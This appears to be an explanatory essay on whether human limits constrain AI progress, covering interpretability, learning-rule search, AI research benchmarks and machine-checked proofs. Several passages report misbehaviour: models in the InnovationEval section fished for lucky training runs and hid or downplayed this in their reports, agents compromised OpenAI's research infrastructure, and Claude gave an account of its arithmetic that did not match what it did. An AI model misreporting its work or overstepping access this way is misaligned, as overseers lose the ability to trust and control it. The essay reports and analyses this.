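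Pooling also adds breadth. If one expert knows medicine and another knows law, a model that learns from both can beat either on a test of both subjects, much as MYCIN benefited from several specialists' knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues say that their experiment shows errors being removed and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Predicting more than the writer knew

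Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An astronomer can record when a measurement ended by looking at a clock, but a network reading the same table has to predict the number. In one such table, the earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at minute 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, predicted that it would end at minute 45. Similarly, a chemist can write down the colour of a solution by looking at it, but a reader needs to know some chemistry to predict the colour.

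This makes Sutton's distinction less sharp than it sounds. Where people keep accurate records, predicting what they will write partly means predicting what happened.

Looking ahead also helps a model predict text. A comment in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an online discussion of Anthropic's research, gives a small example. A model about to write "astronomer" must first write "an" rather than "a", so it helps to have already chosen the noun.

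Anthropic's researchers found a longer-range case in rhyming verse, described in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and examined the network's internal activity before it began the next line. That activity already contained candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", which Claude then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They had expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

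Training rewards a network for predicting the most likely text, however much the network has learned. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, the best prediction is that misconception. A model may therefore have abilities that it doesn't show until somebody trains it to do something other than continue a text plausibly.

### Rewarding results

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The program does not compare attempts with human solutions, so training reinforces an odd method as much as a familiar one if it works.

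Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formally checked proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts. They also quote researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wrote of their own model, "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

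Human text still matters because it gives the process a starting point. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, so it will probably have a success to learn from. A model that produced random symbols might never succeed, which would leave it nothing to learn from. Patel put this to Sutton as the best defence of language models. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose out to others who rely on experience alone.

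Sutton also granted that mathematics is different. A model can have the goal of finding a proof, and working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas people and machines have to learn about the physical world by observing it.

Results since then are strong evidence that language models are not limited to the abilities of the people whose writing they learn from. Language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so there was no human proof for them to copy. GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, mostly in fewer actions than people needed. Its designers supplied the network, the training text and the training procedure, but not the rules of each game or a way to win it.

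The ceiling is more plausible where no program can check the answer. Even there, it may be higher than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Many people, for example, laugh at good jokes they couldn't have written. A model trained on ratings might therefore write better than every rater but still be unable to improve in ways that none of them would notice.

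Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, made a different objection on Sequoia Capital's podcast. Developers now train models partly on artificial data and in simulated worlds, but Javed said people still have to decide which data and simulations are worth making. He asked who would produce them if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, answered that developers can measure which data improve a model, and that some companies have successfully trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed thought that large teams of engineers must have repeatedly corrected those simulations. If he is right, the need for human effort slows the improvement of these systems, which supports the weak claim. It doesn't limit how good they can become, and AI systems have begun to do some of this work.

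### What selects for an animal and what selects for a model

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy argued that training on human text mostly does not produce a human kind of mind, because different pressures shaped people and language models.

Animals had to survive in a dangerous world, so natural selection favoured fear, disgust and the desire for status. In social species it also favoured devoting a great deal of brainpower to understanding allies and rivals. Developers first train language models to imitate text, then to solve set problems. Karpathy thinks the second stage inclines models to guess what a task is testing. Companies also compare versions of a model to see which brings users back, which he thinks encourages flattery.

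He uses the same idea to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails badly at one important task may die, so evolution tends to remove serious gaps. Nothing similar happens to a model that can't count the letters in a word, which for a time even good models couldn't do.

Karpathy's argument resembles Griffiths's, but he focuses on what each process rewarded rather than the limits on each kind of mind. Both make arguments about causes and do not measure what goes on inside a model. Karpathy also admits that the case is muddled because models have absorbed so much that people made. He had earlier compared models to ghosts or spirits in an interview, highlighted by Willison (2025), in which he said he was hesitant to take inspiration from brains.

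### How a model adds 36 and 59

Most adults who add 36 and 59 on paper start with the last digits. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did this sum without writing out any steps, and found two paths working at the same time, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

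When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, but it had actually used a method that was not very human. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written but had to learn to do them without such guidance, so the two skills developed separately. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they explain their choices, relying on a plausible theory instead of observing the cause.

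The model's arithmetic also resembles people's in some ways. Like most people, it had memorised the sums of single digits, and people often estimate an answer before they calculate it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a less familiar method in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has a general-purpose component for addition that represents numbers as positions on circles. Circles suit sums that wrap around. For example, on a dial marked from 0 to 9, nine steps on from 6 lead to 5, and on a dial of twelve months, six steps on from August lead to February.

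Other findings suggest some likeness between language models and people. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. Claude put the answer into the right language near the end of its processing. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

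These findings come from short prompts given to a model that is now old. Even on those prompts, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a researcher needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Developers can explain how they trained a language model but very little of what it learned.

### Whether networks converge on the same picture of the world

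Researchers have also compared networks on a larger scale, without tracing individual calculations. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The numbers in one network's list don't correspond to those in another's, so researchers check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

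In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that the overlap between how vision networks and language models represent captioned photographs grows as the models become more capable. With 1,001 captioned photographs, for example, the overlap can be measured by finding the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly to each photograph, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 30%. Two unrelated networks would have an average overlap of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks are approaching one shared statistical model of reality.

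Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. This is partly because some measures of similarity rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the best match between the larger networks will usually score higher by chance alone.

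To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that photographs no longer matched their captions, repeated the comparison many times, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the growing similarity in the overall arrangement of inputs largely disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, though the distances to those neighbours did not match. They concluded that networks are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how they arrange the inputs as a whole.

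Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about how far this similarity extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share relations between inputs more than exact distances, both locally and across the whole set. Part of its evidence is that networks agree on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links that networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeated the local result.

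Shi and colleagues also think the earlier correction may have removed too much. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend into a falling one, but the trend kept its original direction when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. Another group had reported that the overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test. The ten nearest of a million photographs are much more alike than the ten nearest of a thousand, so networks must make much finer distinctions to pick the same ones. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether networks are converging on a complete map.

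Neuroscientists can make the same kind of comparison with brains by recording which pictures produce similar activity in people who look at them. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is overwhelming evidence that models converge with each other, and even with the human brain, but researchers don't agree on what they are converging to. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) describe one hypothesis, that the features many networks share are the ones most likely to match human brain responses. Gröger and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which models seem most like the brain.

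The networks may have converged because any good learner would find the same categories in the world. AlphaZero seems to be an example of this in chess, since it developed human concepts without seeing human games. Or the networks may be alike because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose which ones to use for training. In either case, two systems can group things the same way and still process them differently, as a person and Claude do when adding 36 and 59.

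### Two ways to misjudge a model

A test designed for people can give the wrong result for a system that works differently. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish competence, what a system can compute in ideal conditions, from performance, what it does in a particular test. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are alert to the first possibility in language models but neglect the second.

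One bias, called Type-I anthropocentrism, is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences such as "The dogs that the man who owns the houses feeds are hungry." But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than the people had been given.

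Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as a fair change to a test. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that models can't really reason by analogy. Others replied that the new version requires counting through the letters, which models did badly, and that counting isn't analogy. Melanie Mitchell, one of the critics, answered that people don't need to count to solve it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that people do keep track of steps along the alphabet but find it so easy that they don't notice.

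Type-II anthropocentrism is the opposite mistake of dismissing a model's success because it used an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf imagined a model that adds correctly with a general method no person uses, and argued that it would be competent at addition. In their view, the method has to work on new cases, which a memorised table of sums would not. The following year, Anthropic found something very like this method in Claude. Claude passes at least part of the test, since the component that handled 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the end of the astronomer's measurement.

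An unfamiliar method still deserves some suspicion, because it may fail where people don't expect it to. A superhuman Go program, for example, lost to a simple encircling trick. People have to search for such failures, as researchers did with the Go program, because comparing the method with a person's won't reveal them.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point, but not as a list of conditions that every mind has to meet. This is their answer to the objection that people are the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of minds that use language and models learn from human writing. A laboratory that ignored their advice could abandon a good design because it failed a badly matched test or succeeded in a way that people don't. If the weak claim is right, this is how progress would be delayed.

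### Four meanings of "alien"

People often call language models alien, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that they may mean different things. Some mean that a model has an unusual origin and mix of abilities. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI used the phrase "alien mind" for systems that are becoming able to do scientific research and use computers, and that exceed people in some respects and just differ from them in others. Others mean that a model might have goals unlike ours, perhaps behind a friendly manner it has learned to act out. A third group uses the word for ideas that scientists were unlikely to think of but could understand once they saw them.

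A person could understand all of these. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger possibility, that a model uses a distinction that people have no adequate concept for. They call the study of such distinctions xeno-interpretability.

Pierucci and colleagues base part of their argument on a count. If a network can be in *N* different states, there are 2^*N* ways to divide those states into two groups. Ten states give 1,024 divisions, and a real network has so many states that people could briefly describe only a tiny share of the divisions. The count is correct but shows very little, because a panel of 40 light switches also has far more possible divisions than anyone could describe, and it has no concepts. The researchers accept that almost all the divisions have no significance for the network, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people can't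 express.

Researchers studying what a language model represents usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, collect examples of it, and look for matching activity in the model. This method can find only concepts the researchers can already name. What they have found so far may therefore be familiar partly because they searched for familiar concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first find a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, then change it and measure the effect on the model's output, and only then try to say what it means. They imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected final chord, and a late step in a computer program that changes the result. The phrase "an expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers all three, but the model's category might be more precise.

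Even if a researcher found such a pattern, it would be hard to show that it was alien in the strongest sense. It could be a mix of ordinary ideas, or a useful category that nobody had named yet. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas through examples alone, and people might learn a language model's categories the same way. If people repeatedly failed to learn one, that would be some evidence that they can't, but it would have the same weakness as Chollet's argument from billions of brains, since the next person to try might succeed.

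## AI systems that design learning algorithms

If human designers limit AI progress, machines that take over some of the design work should find better designs than people have. Samuel wrote his checkers program's learning procedure himself, and DeepMind's researchers wrote AlphaGo Zero's. Researchers have since used automatic search for this kind of work, and more recently language models that propose ideas and run experiments to test them.

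### A learning rule that nobody wrote

A system that learns from rewards needs a rule for updating its network from experience. Samuel's rule compared the program's score for a position with its score one turn later, and treated the later score as the better estimate. AlphaGo Zero's rule moved its forecast of the winner towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search. In both cases, people decided what the program should predict and the target for each prediction.

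Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* appeared in *Nature*, write that experts design such rules by laborious trial and error, guided by experiment, theory and "human intuitions". At Google DeepMind, they built a process that finds the rule instead. They call the result DiscoRL. The process repeats four steps:

1. **Play.** An agent plays a game. Its network outputs π, a list of probabilities for its possible actions, and two more lists of numbers, *y* and *z*. The list *y* depends on what the agent sees, and *z* also depends on the action it might take. Nobody decides in advance what *y* and *z* should mean.
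2. **Set targets.** A second network, the meta-network, receives a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It processes this stretch from the end to the beginning, so later events can affect the targets for earlier moments. For each moment it produces the targets π̂, *ŷ* and *ẑ*.
3. **Learn.** The agent adjusts its weights to reduce *D*(π̂, π) + *D*(*ŷ*, *y*) + *D*(*ẑ*, *z*), where *D* measures how far an output is from its target. The full formula has a few extra terms for predictions whose meanings people did choose.
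4. **Improve the rule.** After several rounds of learning, the process estimates how much reward the agent now earns, and adjusts the meta-network so that its targets will produce agents that earn more.

The fourth step relies on the chain rule from calculus. Let η stand for the meta-network's weights, θ for the agent's weights and *J* for the agent's average total reward. Then

d*J*/dη = d*θ*/dη × d*J*/dθ

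Suppose each network had a single weight. If a small increase in η makes θ rise by twice as much, and a small increase in θ makes *J* rise by three times as much, then raising η by 0.01 raises *J* by about 0.06, so the process raises η. The same principle applies to real networks, although they have far more weights and the computer has to follow the effect of each one through several rounds of the agent's learning. Because the gradient shows which way to change every weight at once, the search is much better informed than Thompson's evolution of circuits, which relied on altering a circuit and measuring whether the change had helped.

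The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Oh and colleagues improved the network by combining gradients from a large population of agents, each playing in its own environment.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* first used 57 Atari games to find a learning rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a detailed summary of the paper, gives Disco57's average Atari score as 13.86 on the usual scale, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The average leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Disco57 beat every published rule that people had designed, including MuZero's, and needed less running time than MuZero.

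The search had used those same 57 games, so a high score on them could mean only that the rule suited those games. A stronger test is to use the rule to train new agents on games that were not part of the search. Disco57 beat existing published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On NetHack, a notoriously complicated dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest without the hand-made subtasks that people often add for such games.

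More varied training environments produced a better rule. Oh and colleagues repeated the search on 103 environments, adding ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional worlds to the Atari games. The new rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Agents trained with it reached human level on Crafter, a survival game that neither search had used.

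People still chose the games and designed the agent's network, the measure of distance between outputs and targets, and the procedure for improving the meta-network. They also supplied the computing power, which was 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours for Disco57 and 2,048 cores for 60 hours for Disco103. This is an example of Ashby's two-stage selection, in which people select a process that then selects the rule.

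DiscoRL's designers could invent learning rules themselves. That was their profession, and several of them had worked on the rules that DiscoRL beat. DiscoRL is therefore a more direct counterexample to the strong claim than AlphaGo Zero. It also supports the weak claim, because an automatic search took under three days to find a rule that researchers had missed for decades. One reason may be that people prefer rules they can write as short equations, while DiscoRL's rule is a neural network. Almost all the evidence comes from games with a fixed set of possible actions, so nobody yet knows whether such a rule would help a robot.

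Researchers can only partly explain what the rule does. The unlabelled predictions tend to rise sharply before large rewards and contain information about how uncertain the agent's later choices will be. They depend on parts of the screen other than those that matter most for choosing an action. When researchers disturbed the predictions for later moments, the targets for earlier moments changed. The search had evidently rediscovered the idea of learning from one's own later predictions, which Samuel used in 1959 and could state in a few sentences. No comparably short description of DiscoRL's version exists.

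### Language models that propose new designs

DiscoRL's process could adjust only numbers within a structure people had fixed. Language models can search more freely because they can write code for a new structure, along with an argument for trying it.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, an AI system that searches for better neural network designs. The first version of the paper describes the pace of AI research as "linearly bounded by human cognitive capacity" and claims that ASI-ARCH "shatters this fundamental constraint".

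ASI-ARCH searched for new designs for linear attention, which is meant to reduce the computation language models need for long texts. A standard transformer compares every word with every other word, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. With linear attention, the longer text needs only about ten times as much computation. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design created by people.

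At the start of each cycle, a language model acting as the researcher received one of the ten best designs so far to modify. It also received four designs from lower in the top 50 as further examples, summaries of earlier experiments, and ideas from published papers. It then wrote a reason for a new design and the code to build it. Separate checks rejected proposals that were too similar to earlier ones or that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict.

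A second component trained a small network with the new design and corrected the code if it failed to run. The design's score gave equal weight to how well the network predicted text, how well it did on benchmarks, and how highly another language model rated the design. A third component analysed the result and stored its conclusions for later cycles. The best designs were then tested in larger networks.

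ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of graphics chip (GPU) time. The current version of the paper reports 105 successful new designs (the first version reported 106). The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a well-known human design, beat it by 0.34. The system also extracted general rules from its 105 designs and applied them to three other design families, raising their scores by 0.14 to 2.05 points. This suggests that what it found is useful beyond DeltaNet.

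The comparison with AlphaGo is still hard to justify. The gain is small, at less than one point, and luck probably contributed because this was the best result among several finalists. The new designs also lose some of the efficiency that linear attention is meant to provide. In a test of five finalists, they needed roughly 40% to 100% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly.

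Few of the ideas were original. In the current version of the paper, Liu and colleagues attribute 48.6% of the ideas behind the 105 best designs to knowledge from human papers and 44.8% to the system's own experiments. Only 6.6% came from neither, compared with 10.1% across all the designs, so the more original proposals seem to have succeeded less often. The best designs mostly recombined gates and convolutions, which people already used. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field, and human researchers make most of their progress this way. But this reliance on existing ideas doesn't fit well with the claim that the system escaped the limits of human thinking.

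The first version also claimed a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs grew in a nearly straight line with computing time. But a design counted as successful if it passed a fixed standard, so the count can keep rising even if later designs are no better than earlier ones. It is therefore weak evidence of how good the best designs will become.

ASI-ARCH shows that AI can carry out a long series of routine experiments without people choosing each one. When Liu and colleagues replaced their own selection of published ideas with one that GPT-5.5 had compiled, the search did about as well, though human papers were still the main source of ideas.

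### Trying to match a human invention

ASI-ARCH made many small changes to an existing design. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI could devise a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a good existing method to improve on. They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The models had no internet access and had never seen the SDPO paper.

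On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, and Sol seems to have got this by copying older methods it had already learned. The method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models presented their results as successes. When their methods failed to help, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Suppose the scores of identical runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Transcripts show that both models recognised this problem and carried on. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is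 a saved copy of a network during training), but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its repeated runs out of its report.

The reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. They explained each mechanism at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using the AI.

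Epoch then tested two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, although its report didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but neither it nor any other model matched the paper's score.

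This is strong evidence that, besides lacking ideas, these models had trouble turning a known idea into a working method. But InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. SDPO is also a demanding standard, since most human researchers don't publish a better training method after one project either.

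Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar result from another benchmark. Five models had 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning problems, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published the same month, gives a much more favourable picture of what models can do. The study separated choosing experiments from running them. The model under test described experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran them and reported the results. The model then used these results to choose the next experiment.

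Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems typical of advanced AI research, such as selecting training data. They recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, who worked with the same coding agent. Models and people had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model gets the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically have matched the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The estimate of the multiplier is imprecise because there were only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

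Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, has doubled about every 15 months and shows no sign of speeding up. So models are improving quickly at reaching results that an expert could reach, but more slowly at surpassing them.

Differences in tasks and models help reconcile the two October studies. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem, a clear score and fast feedback, and another agent wrote the code. Owen and Bye's models had to invent something worth publishing and make it work on their own. Owen and Bye also don't describe InnovationEval results for Opus 5.5. Neither study tested whether a model can decide which problems deserve years of work, which is hard to score because it may take years to find out whether the decision was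 right.

### Research inside the laboratories

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI also reported reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

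An agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person would, so the 3.1 figure does not mean that AI does three-quarters of the research. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Even so, they have replaced some human help. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical support, and one team stopped holding its sessions for answering colleagues' questions.

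Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic acknowledged that its systems could not yet develop their successors on their own.

Researchers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase implies, and a reader of his analysis described one limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding then takes no time at all, they can spend all their time on the other work and complete twice as many projects, so the amount of useful code can at most double. An eightfold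 increase therefore means either that coding can partly replace the other work, for instance by making it easy to test an idea instead of thinking it through, or that much of the extra code adds little.

METR tried to measure progress more directly. Its staff had unusual access to Anthropic, and spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

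These numbers are rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't examine much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

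People still make most of the large decisions. OpenAI's researchers set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a similar division of labour across the industry. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. The Institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a process that needs no human intervention, and considers it uncertain how far or how fast companies will move towards that.

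Chollet's argument about a single brain hardly applies here, because no single brain, human or artificial, does the designing.

### What now slows the work

When a problem has a clear score, a shortage of ideas seems to be the least serious obstacle. DiscoRL's process found a better learning rule without anyone suggesting one, and Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. It is less clear whether AI could choose good problems. Agents at OpenAI do little planning, perhaps because they are bad at it or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

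Execution clearly limited the models in InnovationEval, which could not fully reproduce a method even when they had its description. This is a weakness of the machines, so a designer with a larger working memory would not directly remove it. It may also be temporary, because agents are improving quickly at long programming tasks.

Compute is harder to get around because even a perfect idea usually needs a training run to test it. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so agents don't explain the whole increase. Better judgement can partly make up for scarce chips. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result in half the time on the same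 hardware.

METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on progress at well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to automate, and assumes that the remaining human work will not become a bottleneck.

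Checking could well become that slowest part. If agents report 20 successes a week and a researcher needs half a day to test each report, one person can test only ten a week. Running more agents would lengthen the queue without adding any reliable knowledge. Here human limits affect the speed of research, as the weak claim predicts. The problem is much smaller for DiscoRL, because anyone can test its rule by training new agents and reading their scores, without understanding the rule.

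People also have to check that the agents are doing only what they should. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on Astra because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. The computing assigned to that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing to other models. The restrictions therefore slowed work on Astra much more than they slowed research as a whole.

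AI can also take over some of the checking. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor inspect every submission for cheating, and they examined by hand only the ones it flagged. This saved them most of the reading, but they depended on the auditor to detect anything wrong with the rest.

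## Machine-made proofs and what people can understand

People may not be able to check research as fast as AI produces it, but mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof that no person has read. Mathematicians can therefore be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Recent mathematics has several examples of results produced without being understood, although the argument about human cognitive limits treats producing a result and understanding it as one achievement.

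### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.)

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. Suppose it contained a country with only three neighbours. If we shrink that country to nothing, four colours are enough for the smaller map. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Four colours would then be enough for the original map too, so the smallest counterexample can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one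 of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to rule them all out.

Nobody could check the computer's work by hand, and some mathematicians refused to call it a proof. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how researchers adapted by publishing code that others could run, keeping the calculations separate from the rest of the argument, and adding tests that would expose obvious errors. Mistakes could also go unnoticed in proofs that people could read. Alfred Kempe published such a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody published the mistake in it for 11 years.

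People understood Appel and Haken's strategy and why it would work if the computer could rule out every arrangement. They knew that each arrangement fails, but they had no general reason why all of them do.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour proof that a computer could check from beginning to end. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many people now write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it. Each step is simple, so nobody has to hold the whole argument in mind.

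The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might type this into Lean using its natural numbers, which include zero. The statement would look right but be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. But as Klowden and Tao point out, an AI could produce a valid formal proof that the statement is false, and someone might then think the AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

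Buzzard recommends four questions about any Lean proof, especially one that AI has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. The first can be hard, and needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject. For example, the AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

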